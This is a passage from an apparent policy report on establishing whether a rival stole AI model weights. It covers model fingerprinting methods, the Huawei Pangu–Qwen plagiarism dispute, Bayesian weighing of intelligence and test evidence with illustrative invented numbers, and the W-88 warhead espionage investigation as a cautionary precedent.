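W is the output matrix, γ and β are two more lists of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists item by item. To test an output, the investigator reverses the calculation and checks whether the resulting x has length 1. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports this test on outputs from popular open models. The true source fitted better than any other model by several orders of magnitude. Fitting an unknown ellipse takes work that grows with the sixth power of the length of the internal list, so doubling the length multiplies the work by 64. Forging a commercial model's signature is therefore impractical with known methods.

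The signature was precise enough to distinguish the final Olmo 2 from a version saved shortly before the end of its training, so training a stolen copy a little further would change it too. The test would therefore mainly catch a rival that runs a stolen model unchanged. It also requires the rival's service to return probabilities for thousands of words at each step. Someone independent should collect the rival's outputs, because the developer could generate outputs from its own model and claim they came from the rival.

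### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A dispute in July 2025 showed that comparing two models' weights may not prove that one was built from the other. Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, on 30 June. On 4 July, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Qwen's weights were already public, so the paper accused Huawei of plagiarism and false documentation, not of breaking in to steal them.

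The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), takes the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query matrix, which gives a sequence with one number per layer. It does the same for the three other attention matrices, then correlates each sequence with the matching sequence from the other model. For Pangu and Qwen the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Among the twelve models compared, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

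Other evidence came from Huawei's published code, which still contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to Zhang (2025) in TMTPost. An anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Pangu also accused colleagues of relabelling other companies' models. A real insider might know which weights the training had started from, but readers couldn't check the writer's job or access. A South China Morning Post headline also refers to whistle-blowers (*Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*).

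Huawei denied the claim on 5 July. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab admitted to using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. That would account for the copyright notice, because a company can borrow the program that runs a model and still train its own weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives.

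The statistic reduces the millions of weights in each layer to one number, so each model is represented by a sequence with only one entry per layer. If the numbers rise steadily with depth in two models, the sequences will correlate strongly even if the models are unrelated. The layers also aren't independent observations, so an ordinary significance test makes a coincidence look much rarer than it is. Some of the paper's own controls correlated more strongly than its average suggests, with correlations between Qwen models of different sizes and generations reaching 0.9, not far below the 0.927 for Pangu.

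Later tests of the method had mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein report that it found 99.2% of related models on a public benchmark at a 1% false-positive rate, but note that it yields a similarity score and not a p-value. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found that it gave high scores to models with a common base, but that its scores for independent models overlapped with those for separately trained models in the same series. So the statistic seems good for choosing which pairs to investigate, but a score of 0.927 was not enough to support an accusation of fraud. HonestAGI could have tried the much stronger test that Zhu and colleagues had published five months earlier, since both sets of weights were public.

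Even a sound match may only show that both models descend from the same published model, so an investigator should compare the suspect with published models as well as with the supposed victim. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download. *Models don't have passports*, by Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), describes Nvidia models that openly descend from Alibaba's Qwen. A developer that trained its closed model from its own random starting weights has a much simpler case, because no published ancestor could explain a match.

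Chang and colleagues treat a fingerprint as a signal that two models may be related, and they require documents, verification of the saved weights, or authoritative third-party analysis as proof. That standard is sensible for similarity scores like theirs, which aren't calibrated probabilities. It would be too cautious for a valid p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰, which is enough to establish that two models share an origin, but not which came first or whether someone had permission.

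### Getting the rival's weights

Comparing the weights is easiest when the rival publishes its own, because anyone with a copy of the original can then do it. But a thief would avoid publishing, so the models that outsiders can test most easily are probably the least likely to be stolen. An intelligence service may also recover a copy of the rival's weights, though this raises the difficulties about the copy's origin described earlier.

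Both companies could instead let a trusted third party compare their models. SELF assumes this arrangement, with an examiner who has temporary access to both sets of weights. Finlayson's lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (2026) listed a related proposal, weight escrow, in which companies deposit weights with a neutral body and certified auditors examine them under confidentiality agreements. The examiner would need to confirm that the rival had handed over the model it actually runs, for example by checking a few full probability outputs from the public service against the output layer of the deposited weights. No such check could find a second model that the rival kept on a private server.

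The examiner should also choose the method. The SELF paper shows that an accuser can make unrelated models look similar under HuRef, an older method, by carefully selecting the input text. Tests that use only the weights avoid this problem.

A court can order a company to disclose its weights during discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence. But it has little power over a foreign company with no assets or staff within its reach, and even a domestic accuser must first get its case to discovery. When Judge Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret claims against OpenAI, she found that xAI had not alleged facts connecting OpenAI's own conduct to its former employees' alleged theft. Sarah Tishler of the law firm Beck Reed Riden points out that even if xAI had alleged such facts, it would have faced the problem of showing that a stolen file had influenced any OpenAI model.

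In other industries, courts have accepted indirect evidence that a company used a rival's code. The self-driving company WeRide accused former executives of taking its source code to a new competitor, AllRide. WeRide's expert testified that AllRide couldn't have developed the driving abilities it demonstrated within ten weeks of an employee's departure. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where WeRide's code would need it. The court granted a preliminary injunction. In another case, Autodesk alleged that a competitor's software had bugs identical to its own that only copied code could explain, and the court let the claim proceed.

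Both arguments are weaker for AI models. Tishler notes that sudden gains are common in the industry. A distilled model can also learn its teacher's mistakes from its output, whereas ordinary software doesn't acquire another program's bugs that way. Tishler advises companies to demand early that the other side preserve its engineering records, because a guilty defendant would most want to destroy those.

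Much of the difficulty she describes applies to stolen code and methods, which may shape a new model without leaving a recognisable part in it. Even the model's developers may be unable to say what a particular file contributed. Stolen weights are easier to trace after discovery, because an expert can compare two sets of weights without understanding how either model works. A match with a model the rival has in service would establish use as well as possession.

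### Why the government needs the developer

Suppose an intelligence service recovers a weight file from the rival's network. The government can run the model and compare it with every published one. If it matches none of them, it may be stolen, or it may be the rival's own work. To find out, the government needs to compare it with the suspected original, which only the developer has. Finlayson lists the lack of such a reference as an open problem in tracing models.

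Investigators can partly get around this if the file is an unaltered copy of a model that the developer sells. They can quietly buy access and put the same questions to both. If the developer's service returns enough probabilities, they can also check whether its outputs fit the ellipse they calculate from the recovered file. Neither approach works for an unreleased model, and further training by the rival would spoil the ellipse test and weaken the comparison of answers.

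In the remaining cases, the government could give the recovered file to the developer, but that would reveal what it had found and perhaps how. Or it could ask for the developer's weights, which the developer would be reluctant to copy to another site. A smaller exchange would be safer. The developer could compute a fingerprint like SELF's and hand over 4,096 numbers, far too few to run the model. If the rival's file is an exact copy, a cryptographic hash would be enough to show it, since two files share this short code only if they are identical. But the hashes won't match if the rival has changed even one weight.

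If developers deposited fingerprints of all their important models in advance, the government could make a first comparison without alerting anyone. Otherwise it has to ask the developer, and an engineer who gets an urgent request for the fingerprint of one unreleased model will probably guess why.

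## How should the two kinds of evidence be combined?

An analyst who has both intelligence reports and behavioral evidence should estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be if the rival had stolen the weights, if it had only distilled the original model, and if it had done neither. If the pieces of evidence are independent, she can then multiply their probabilities for each hypothesis. Checking whether a source's story and a test result are independent takes much longer than the multiplication, and it can change the answer by half.

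### Theft, distillation or neither

Earlier examples compared theft with everything else. Distillation can produce so much of the same evidence that it needs its own place in the calculation. Let T mean that the rival built the suspect model on stolen weights, whether or not it also distilled. Let D mean that it distilled the original without using stolen weights, and N that it did neither, which covers honest work, useful hires and published ancestors. Exactly one of these must be true. (A rival that keeps a stolen copy and never uses it counts under D or N here, because its public model would look the same.)

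For any evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / [P(T) × P(E | T) + P(D) × P(E | D) + P(N) × P(E | N)]

P(T) is the prior probability of theft, and P(E | T) is the probability of seeing the evidence if T is true. The denominator adds up the probabilities of all the ways the evidence could have arisen, and the numerator is the part of that sum that involves theft.

All the numbers in this example are invented.

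| | Theft (T) | Distillation (D) | Neither (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| A human source reports that the rival has the weights | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| The models' answers match | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| The rival's model shows a capability jump | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The 0.15 allows for employees who say "we have the American model" when they mean a folder of its answers. If the analyst sees all three signs, she multiplies down each column:

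T: 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.00324

D: 0.58 × 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.01566

N: 0.40 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00004

These add up to 0.01894. Theft accounts for 0.00324 of that, or about 17%, and distillation for about 83%. The probability of neither is 0.2%.

The three signs nearly rule out the possibility that neither theft nor distillation occurred, but they barely help distinguish theft from distillation. Together they are 1,620 times as probable under theft as under neither, and only 6 times as probable under theft as under distillation. Distillation was 29 times as probable as theft before we considered the signs, so it is still almost 5 times as probable afterward.

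The signs also raised the probability of distillation from 58% to 83%. People often fail to notice when evidence supports both a hypothesis and its main rival, an error that *Individuals vs. BARD*, a 2020 test of software for intelligence analysts, calls the "zero-sum fallacy". An official who hears that new evidence has made theft eight times as probable may well assume that it has made distillation less probable.

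Lumping D and N together would overstate the probability of theft. Averaged over all the cases without theft, the three signs have probabilities of about 0.10, 0.38 and 0.22, and an analyst who used those averages would put theft at about 29%. But the human report makes N much less probable, so if there was no theft, there was most likely distillation. The other two signs are common in distilled models, so their averages are too low once the report is taken into account.

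Suppose investigators obtain the rival's weights and run a weight-level test, which comes out positive with probability 0.8 under T and 0.01 under D or N. A positive result raises the probability of theft from 17% to about 94%, and a negative result lowers it to about 4%. A positive result is 80 times as likely under theft as under distillation, while the other three signs together are only 6 times as likely.

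Good weight-level tests almost never match unrelated models by chance, but the 0.01 also covers mislabelled files and cases where both companies started from the same published model. If these were common enough to raise the figure to 0.05, a positive result would bring the probability of theft to only 77%. The 0.8 is below 1 because the rival might disguise the weights or hand over a different model.

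Other evidence can make theft less probable by offering another explanation for the signs. Suppose the developer's account records prove that the rival collected millions of answers. That rules out N and explains the matching answers. If only a third of rivals that use stolen weights also distil on that scale, the probability of theft falls from 17% to about 6%. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes the same pattern, known as explaining away, with a wet lawn. The wet grass makes both rain and a sprinkler more probable, but learning that it rained should return the sprinkler's probability to its original level. In the BARD researchers' own experiments, people had trouble making this adjustment.

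### When two signs have one origin

Multiplying down the columns assumes that the signs are independent *within* each hypothesis. Among rivals that distilled, for instance, a human report must be equally likely whether or not the model's answers match. Both signs are more common among distillers than among honest developers, but the separate columns already account for that.

Suppose the human source works for the rival but got his story from news articles about the matching answers. He would have told it whatever his employer had done, so his report is equally probable under all three hypotheses and doesn't help distinguish them. The analyst should remove that row, which lowers the probability of theft from 17% to about 9%. This is circular reporting, because the informant is repeating the test result. It is harder to spot than two informants repeating each other because an interview and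 a test score look so different.

The analyst usually won't know whether the source is repeating public talk, but she can allow for the possibility. If public talk alone would produce such a report 10% of the time, whether or not there was a theft, the probability of theft is about 14%. If it would do so half the time, the probability is about 10%, and the report adds almost nothing. The report is much stronger evidence if an officer recorded it before anyone published the match. It is also stronger if it contains something the public discussion didn't, such as the name of the server that holds the files.

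Matching answers and a capability jump are probably dependent even if nobody shares information, because a company that distils heavily is likely to get a model that is both stronger and more like its teacher. In the most extreme case, every theft or distillation that causes a jump also causes a match. The match is then certain given the jump, so it adds no evidence, and the probability of theft is about 12% instead of 17%.

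Two output tests also provide overlapping evidence. If the companies trained on similar texts, the scores on both tests can rise, so a second match is weaker evidence than its published error rate implies. An output test and a weight-level test overlap in the same way when both models descend from the same published model. An investigator who has ruled out a shared published ancestor can treat the weight-level test as mostly new evidence.

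Human reports and weight-level tests are usually independent, because what an informant says doesn't affect the numbers in a file. They aren't independent when the informant supplied the file, because a match can't confirm his account of where he got it.

The developer's security records and a report from inside the rival company are probably the best pair. They come from different organisations, were made for different purposes, and address different questions, namely whether a copy left the developer and whether the rival received it. But the analyst should still check whether the developer told the intelligence service about the intrusion before the service questioned its source.

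### Letting one kind of evidence direct the search for the other

An intelligence report can make a behavioral test much more informative by indicating which model version to test for. Suppose the developer has saved 30 versions of its models and compares the suspect model with all of them. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 26%. If a source has named one version, the developer can compare the suspect model with that version alone, which keeps the chance of a false match at 1%.

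A source's report is most useful if it names an unreleased version as the stolen one. A distiller can't easily get answers from a model the developer never offered to customers, so a match with that version would help distinguish theft from distillation. The developer should still compare the suspect model with neighbouring versions, because successive versions resemble each other and a released one may match just as well.

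Behavioral evidence can also guide the search for intelligence. An output test may show that a rival's model resembles an unreleased version from March. An intelligence service can then estimate roughly when the weights were copied and choose whose messages from that spring to reread. Intercepts that predate the test are especially useful because the people speaking couldn't have heard about it.

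An officer questioning a live source should ask which models he has seen and let him supply the details. If she asks whether his company has the March version, she has given him the name, and his later use of it is very weak evidence.

Directed searches also produce more evidence about their targets. A service that questions ten people at one company and nobody at its competitors will hear more rumours of theft by that company, even if all the companies are equally innocent. The analyst therefore needs to know how many people the service questioned, and what the people who reported no rumours said.

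### Keeping the tester from knowing too much

Knowing about a report can affect how someone interprets an ambiguous test result. The Marines at Phu Bai read a threat into an order that named no target because they knew about the earlier attack. A tester who knows that an informant has accused a company could easily read a score just below the threshold as evidence of theft.

Suppose a weight-level test gives a clear match in 80% of thefts and 1% of other cases, and an unclear result in 10% of both. An unclear result should leave the probability of theft at 17%, because it is equally likely whether or not a theft occurred. But if testers record every unclear result as a match, they will report a match in 90% of thefts and 11% of other cases. The likelihood ratio falls from 80 to about 8. A reported match then supports only a 63% probability of theft, while officials who rely on the published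 error rates will think it is 94%.

This can happen even when the tester is honest. She may rerun an unclear test with new prompts, which seems like good practice, but stop as soon as one run gives a match. With five independent runs and a 1% false-positive rate per run, the chance of a false match is nearly 5%. The analyst will also count the report twice, once directly as evidence and once through its effect on the tester.

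Blind testing would prevent most of this. A coordinator who knows about the report would give the tester perhaps 20 models under code names. One would be the suspect, and the others would include versions derived from the original, unrelated models, and several students that the developer had distilled from the original for the test. The tester would write down her method and threshold, score every model, and hand in the scores before learning which was which.

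The distilled students are the most important models in the line-up, because they show how often the test flags distillation as theft. If the suspect scores no higher than they do, a match is weak evidence of theft, even if the suspect scores far above the unrelated models. The derived versions show whether the test can detect theft at all under these conditions.

Hiding a model's identity from the tester is hard, because its answers may include its maker's name and an experienced tester may recognise a famous model by its style. The coordinator can pass the answers through software that removes names and standardises the formatting, and a program can do the scoring. A weight file is even harder to disguise, since its size alone may identify it. For weight-level tests, it is probably more useful to fix the calculation in advance, so that the tester has no choices to make, than to attempt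 blinding.

The BARD experiment suggests a way to check whether the blinding works. Its researchers worried that markers would recognise reports written with their software and grade them more generously. They disguised 30 reports to look as if they came from the other group, then gave some markers the originals and others the disguised versions. They detected no effect on the scores. A coordinator could likewise give a tester the same model twice, hinting the second time that it was the suspect, and see whether the tester's conclusion changed.

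The intelligence service should take the same precaution with its sources. Under the Admiralty code, a report gets a higher rating when it agrees with other information, so an officer who has heard about a positive test will count that result in her rating. She should rate the source and the report before she hears about the test. One analyst eventually has to see everything, but the tester and the officer should make their judgments separately before the analyst combines them.

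### What experiments found about structured methods

Intelligence agencies already have a well-known method for weighing rival explanations, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised. An analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. She rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, then adds up only the inconsistencies. She judges the hypothesis with the fewest to be the most likely. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a description of the method, calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process".

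ACH would do badly on the example above. The human report, the matching answers and the capability jump are all consistent with both theft and distillation, so the two hypotheses would tie with no inconsistencies. ACH treats tied hypotheses as about equally probable, but distillation is nearly five times as probable as theft here. The table leaves out the priors and how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis. Dhami and two colleagues (2019) point out that ACH will depart from Bayes' theorem when, among other things, the priors are far from equal, as they are in this example (2% and 58%).

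The experimental record is also poor. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six invented police cases. In each, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist, using a background check and two informants with Admiralty ratings. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use ACH and let the rest use any method they liked.

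Before seeing any cases, the participants had estimated how likely claims with different ratings were to be accurate. On average they said 83% for an A1 claim and 59% for a C3 claim. For an F3 claim, which comes from a source nobody can judge, the average was 44%, which would make such a report slight evidence against whatever it claimed. The researchers then used each person's own estimates to calculate what that person should conclude.

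Take someone who reads "likely" as 75%, F3 as 55% and A1 as 95%. The background check says that the suspect is likely to be a street artist. An F3 informant agrees, which raises the probability to

0.55 × 0.75 / (0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25) ≈ 79%

An A1 informant then says that he is a gang member, and the probability of a street artist drops to about 16%.

Most people didn't move nearly that far. Their own numbers implied probabilities that averaged 33 points away from 50%, but after the researchers adjusted their answers to add up to 100%, those answers averaged only 13 points away. Before that adjustment, the two probabilities added up to 113–121% on average, depending on the cases, even though exactly one hypothesis had to be true. ACH made no significant difference to any of this. Its users were slightly less consistent between pairs of cases that were mirror images of each other. They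 also gave evidence they considered no better than a coin toss about a third of the weight they gave evidence they considered certain.

These participants weren't analysts, and practised users might do better. But Karvetski and Mandel also summarise an earlier experiment with working intelligence analysts, in which those told to use ACH relied less on the base rates, gave less coherent probabilities and were marginally less accurate than the others.

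In another experiment, ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and they did so even more when the researchers made the duplication more obvious. An analyst filling in an ACH table about stolen weights would therefore probably give separate rows to the informant and the public talk he was repeating.

Telling people to use Bayes' theorem may not help either. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into steps, and neither improved accuracy or the handling of correlated evidence. Two simple corrections made afterwards gave large gains: adjusting each person's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100%, and combining the judgments of several people.

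The most encouraging result comes from BARD, a program funded by the American intelligence agencies' research body. Users draw a diagram of which events cause which and enter the probabilities, and the software does the calculation. A 2020 experiment compared 25 teams using BARD with 58 people working alone with ordinary office software and, if they wanted, pen-and-paper methods. On each of three problems, the average team scored between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations higher than the average individual. One problem was about explaining away. Another was about dependent evidence, and the teams' advantage on it was the smallest of the three but still very large.

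The comparison favoured BARD in several ways. Its designers ran the experiment and chose problems that suited it. They also compared teams with individuals, so teamwork may account for part of the gain, although in a separate experiment individuals using BARD also did better than a control group. About half the participants dropped out before the end. An independent test of BARD and three other systems lost so many volunteers that it ended early without useful results.

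Still, drawing the diagram seems especially useful for suspected weight theft. An analyst who has to draw an arrow from "matching answers" through "news coverage" to "informant's report" is less likely to count the report as separate evidence. She can draw the diagram on paper, ask several colleagues to estimate the probabilities independently, average their estimates, and use a computer for the multiplication.

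### Aren't the numbers just guesses?

Combining the evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios means relying mostly on guesses. Nobody has counted how often informants report a theft that didn't happen, and nobody has a good prior for theft. The errors multiply too, so if three likelihood ratios are each twice as large as they should be, their product is eight times too large. The result looks precise, and a minister may remember a figure like "17%" long after she has forgotten that someone guessed the inputs. An analyst who wants a particular answer can also keep adjusting the numbers until she gets it.

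The BARD experiment doesn't answer this objection, because its problems supplied the probabilities. Its researchers compare their software to a calculator, which gives the right answer if people enter the right numbers. It is still unknown whether such tools help analysts who have to invent the numbers.

The best reply is that an analyst can vary the guesses and see which of them matter. The following table starts from the three signs in the example, before any weight-level test, and changes one number at a time. (When the prior for theft changes, the other two priors keep the same proportions.)

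| Number changed | Range tried | Resulting probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for theft | 0.5% to 17% | 5% to 67% |
| Matching answers, if distilled | 0.05 to 0.9 | 71% to 12% |
| Human report, if distilled | 0.05 to 0.30 | 38% to 9% |
| Capability jump, if distilled | 0.1 to 0.6 | 38% to 9% |
| Human report, if neither | 0.005 to 0.10 | 17% throughout |

It is worth debating how often distilled models match their teachers, and the distilled students in a blind test could settle the question. Debating how often honest companies attract false reports would waste time here because that rate hardly changes the result.

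The table also supports getting the rival's weights if possible. With any one of these changes, a positive weight-level test would bring the probability of theft to at least 80%, and a negative one would leave it at 33% or less. So people who disagree about the prior or the informant could still agree that the test was worth running, and would mostly agree on what its result meant.

Changing one number at a time understates the uncertainty, though. The probability of theft falls below 1% if the analyst chooses every number in the table to favour distillation, and rises above 99% if she chooses them all to favour theft. These inputs are too uncertain to justify telling a minister that the probability is 17%. But even with the numbers most favourable to distillation, a positive weight-level test would raise the probability of theft from under 1% to about 40%.

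An analyst who writes that theft is "unlikely" without giving numbers has still guessed how common theft is and how far to trust the informant, but her readers can't see the guesses or test what happens if they are wrong. She would do better to publish a range for each input, say which inputs come from measurements, and give the result as a range too. Some of these ranges could shrink. For example, the developers' answers to Khanna about known attempts to steal their weights would give analysts a better basis for the prior.

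## How was a similar question handled when a warhead design was thought stolen?

In the 1990s, American agencies used technical evidence and a document provided by a volunteer to judge whether China had stolen the design of the W-88 nuclear warhead. They established that China had some secret details of the design, but not how much those details had helped China's own warheads, and they never publicly identified who had leaked them. The FBI spent almost three years investigating one suspect and his wife, partly because an Energy Department office misreported what the government's weapons designers had concluded.

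### The tests and the document

The W-88 is the warhead of the Trident submarine missile. It explodes with a force of about 500 kilotons and fits inside a cone less than six feet tall, according to the Arms Control Association. China's long-range missiles carried much bulkier warheads, comparable to American ones of the 1950s. Between 1992 and 1996, China conducted nuclear tests that American analysts interpreted as work on a small, light warhead.

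Foreign instruments can estimate the force of an underground explosion but not the weight of the device, so the analysts inferred its size from the force of the explosions, China's testing habits and its plans for mobile missiles, which need light warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* reports that officials didn't think Chinese science was advanced enough to produce such warheads unaided, so the jump in capability made them suspect theft.

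In 1995 a Chinese volunteer approached the CIA outside China and handed over a pile of documents. One, which Chinese officials had stamped "Secret", contained design information on the W-88 and technical details of other American warheads. The Cox Committee, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox, investigated technology transfers to China in 1998. It wrote in *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999) that China's nuclear tests had raised suspicions of theft and that the document "definitely confirmed" those suspicions.

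That wording conflates possession with use. The document was good evidence that China possessed secret facts about an American warhead, and the tests were evidence that China was developing small warheads. Neither showed that the devices China tested used those facts. According to the committee, the document used American warheads as the standard for judging Chinese ones. Engineers might write that whether they were copying a design or comparing their own with the best foreign one.

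The two kinds of evidence weren't fully independent either. The Congressional Research Service, in *China* (2006), notes that suspicions about the W-88 led analysts to re-examine the tests, so some analysts already had theft in mind when they did so.

### What the weapons designers concluded

In the summer of 1995 the Energy Department's intelligence office, under Notra Trulock, assembled a panel to assess the evidence. It included weapons designers from the national laboratories and analysts from the intelligence agencies. The best public account of its work is in *The Predicate* (2000), by the Attorney General's Review Team, a Justice Department group under the prosecutor Randy Bellows that reviewed the whole investigation. *The Predicate* reports that the panel summed up its views in nine bullet points on two pages, with dissent on only two of the points.

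Censors have blacked out most of the bullet points, but the review team describes the main conclusions. The designers found that China had obtained a limited amount of classified information, which had helped by showing what was achievable and which approaches to avoid. But they concluded that China might have made the advance seen in its weapons programme by itself.

In August 1995 an FBI agent reported that people at the Livermore laboratory and the CIA thought China could reasonably have done the work alone. They considered the matter "a non-issue", but people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the W-88, disagreed. In October the agent reported that the experts roughly agreed that China could possibly have managed without help, but probably hadn't. If there had been a leak, it could have come from any of several organisations. Both reports were hearsay, and the review team found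 errors in the first.

The Cox Committee rejected the idea that China had developed small warheads alone. It noted that China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests since 1964, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and 210 by France. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a latecomer should need fewer tests. It already knows that small warheads are possible, and it has more published physics and faster computers than the pioneers had. Without knowing how many fewer tests it should need, one can't infer much from China's total.

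Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who took part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, offered another explanation. They told him that China had begun research on small warheads in the 1970s but had not succeeded until a test in September 1992 because it lacked supercomputers. The Chinese scientists had an obvious interest in denying theft. Still, warheads can improve suddenly when a shortage of computing power eases, and so can AI models.

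### How the investigation went wrong

Trulock's office briefed the FBI orally on 31 October 1995, with no weapons designer in the room, and the FBI never received the panel's two pages. The office presented one participant's view as the panel's unanimous conclusion and made the loss of information sound much larger than the designers had judged it. The review team concluded that, as a result, the FBI "investigated the wrong crime" until early 1999.

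A chance to correct the mistake came in 1997, when the White House asked the CIA for its own assessment. The analysts had about two weeks and didn't interview the panel's experts. Editors then cut many of the analysts' caveats to shorten the paper. The paper still contradicted what the Energy Department had told the FBI, but the agents running the case didn't notice.

The CIA also attached the FBI's summary of its investigation, which relied on the mistaken briefing. The review team called this "an amazing example of circular reasoning". A White House reader might have thought the FBI had independently confirmed the Energy Department's account.

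Meanwhile the Energy Department looked for a suspect by checking lists to see who had both worked on the W-88 and either travelled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. It concentrated on the laboratories, especially Los Alamos. It had no system that recorded its headquarters staff's foreign travel in the relevant years, and it didn't look further into whether the source was at headquarters. In its final report, in May 1996, the department singled out Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, as "the only individual identified during this inquiry" who had the opportunity, the motivation and legitimate access.

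Key facts about the W-88 warhead had been available to many government and military bodies since at least 1983, according to *Assessments* (1999) by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a panel of outside advisers. In September 1996 a weapons scientist told the FBI much the same thing, saying that the Navy and contractors would also have the plans because the warhead was in service. The FBI recorded the interview but didn't follow it up.

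A narrow search can make an innocent person look uniquely suspicious. Suppose 2,000 people had the information, one of them leaked it, and the leaker is certain to fit the suspicious profile. About 1% of the innocent people, or roughly 20, also fit it. Investigators check only 100 of the 2,000, chosen without regard to guilt, and find exactly one who fits. He is the only match they found, but the chance that he is the leaker is just 5%, the same as the chance that the leaker was among the 100 they checked.

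The review team concluded in *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* that Lee deserved to be investigated, but not as one of only two suspects. It found no evidence that racial bias had led investigators to choose him, and blamed careless work instead.

Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. In March 1999 he let the FBI search his office, which led to the discovery that he had copied nuclear weapons files. The Justice Department indicted him that December on 59 felony counts of mishandling that information, which was not classified at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service. He spent nine months in jail without bail. On 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information, and the judge apologised to him.

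The review team's executive summary presents the copying as serious and describes some of the files as among the country's most prized nuclear secrets. But the copying didn't explain how China had learned about the W-88. Investigators who look for a weight thief among an AI developer's staff will probably also find unauthorised copies and broken rules. Those findings may justify dismissing or prosecuting someone, but they aren't evidence that a rival has the weights.

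By then the FBI had widened its W-88 investigation. In 2000 the press reported that the FBI was focusing on the Pentagon, its facilities and its contractors.

### When the other side sends the source

By mid-1996 the CIA had decided that the volunteer was working for Chinese intelligence, according to the Cox Committee's *Cox Report Overview*. On 29 July the agency alerted everyone who had received the document. The FBI suspended its investigation of Lee, then resumed it within weeks, after the Energy Department said it stood by its analysis.

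It was reasonable to stick to the conclusion that China had the information, because American designers could compare the document with the real W-88, and nobody could have invented secret details that turned out to be correct. That conclusion depended much less on the volunteer's honesty than the germ factory claims depended on Curveball's, since no American had ever seen the factories.

His employers could still mislead the Americans about anything the Americans couldn't check. They chose which document to send and what to leave out. PFIAB wrote that "serious questions" remained about when and why someone had written the document, and why the Americans had received it. The document also couldn't show whether Chinese designers had used the information. A service that wanted to exaggerate China's progress might have chosen a document like this.

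The Congressional Research Service lists several possible explanations. China might have wanted to make its nuclear deterrent more credible, provoke a disruptive hunt for spies in the United States, or cast suspicion on Chinese students there so that they would come home. It might also have made a mistake. A rival of China could have planted the papers, or the volunteer could have sold them for his own benefit. The review team adds that China might have been testing whether some of the information was true by watching how the Americans reacted. In that case, even a secret investigation could help China if news of it leaked.

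The FBI apparently accepted the CIA's warning about the volunteer and did not try to question him for leads until 1999. That seems a mistake, because even a planted source whom investigators don't believe may reveal something useful, such as who gave him the papers.

### What the official reviews concluded

Three reviews came out within two months in 1999, and Bellows's followed in May 2000. A large group that included weapons designers wrote the intelligence agencies' damage assessment, which was published with the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999). The group's leader, Robert Walpole, told its members to distinguish what they knew, didn't know and couldn't know from what they judged or speculated.

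| Review | Did China have American secrets? | How much did they help? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA damage assessment, April 1999 | Yes, through espionage | They "probably accelerated" work on future weapons, but nobody can determine their share |
| Cox Committee, May 1999 | Yes, on seven warheads | Small warheads before the 1996 test ban would have been "virtually impossible" without them |
| PFIAB, June 1999 | Yes, including some still highly sensitive | It substantially agreed with the damage assessment |
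| Attorney General's Review Team, May 2000 | Yes, a limited amount | It endorsed the designers' panel, which had concluded that China might have made the advance alone |

All four agreed that China had American secrets, which the document was enough to establish. They disagreed about how much those secrets had helped, and neither the document nor the tests could settle that. The damage assessment also listed scientific contacts, publications, press leaks, declassified material and China's own work as sources of China's progress. A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that experts couldn't determine how much China had got from espionage.

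The Cox Committee reached the strongest conclusion with little time to investigate. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* says the committee's staff learned of the W-88 loss only in mid-October 1998, and that the committee held two hearings on it before approving its report in December. Wolfgang Panofsky of Stanford later wrote that the committee had either greatly overstated the effect of the losses or not stated it at all. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that almost all its important findings relied on classified information. He may have been right, but outsiders couldn't check. The damage assessment seems the most reliable of the three 1999 accounts, because weapons designers helped write it and independent experts reviewed it before its release.

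China denied the theft in July 1999 and said that it had mastered the technology through its own efforts.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

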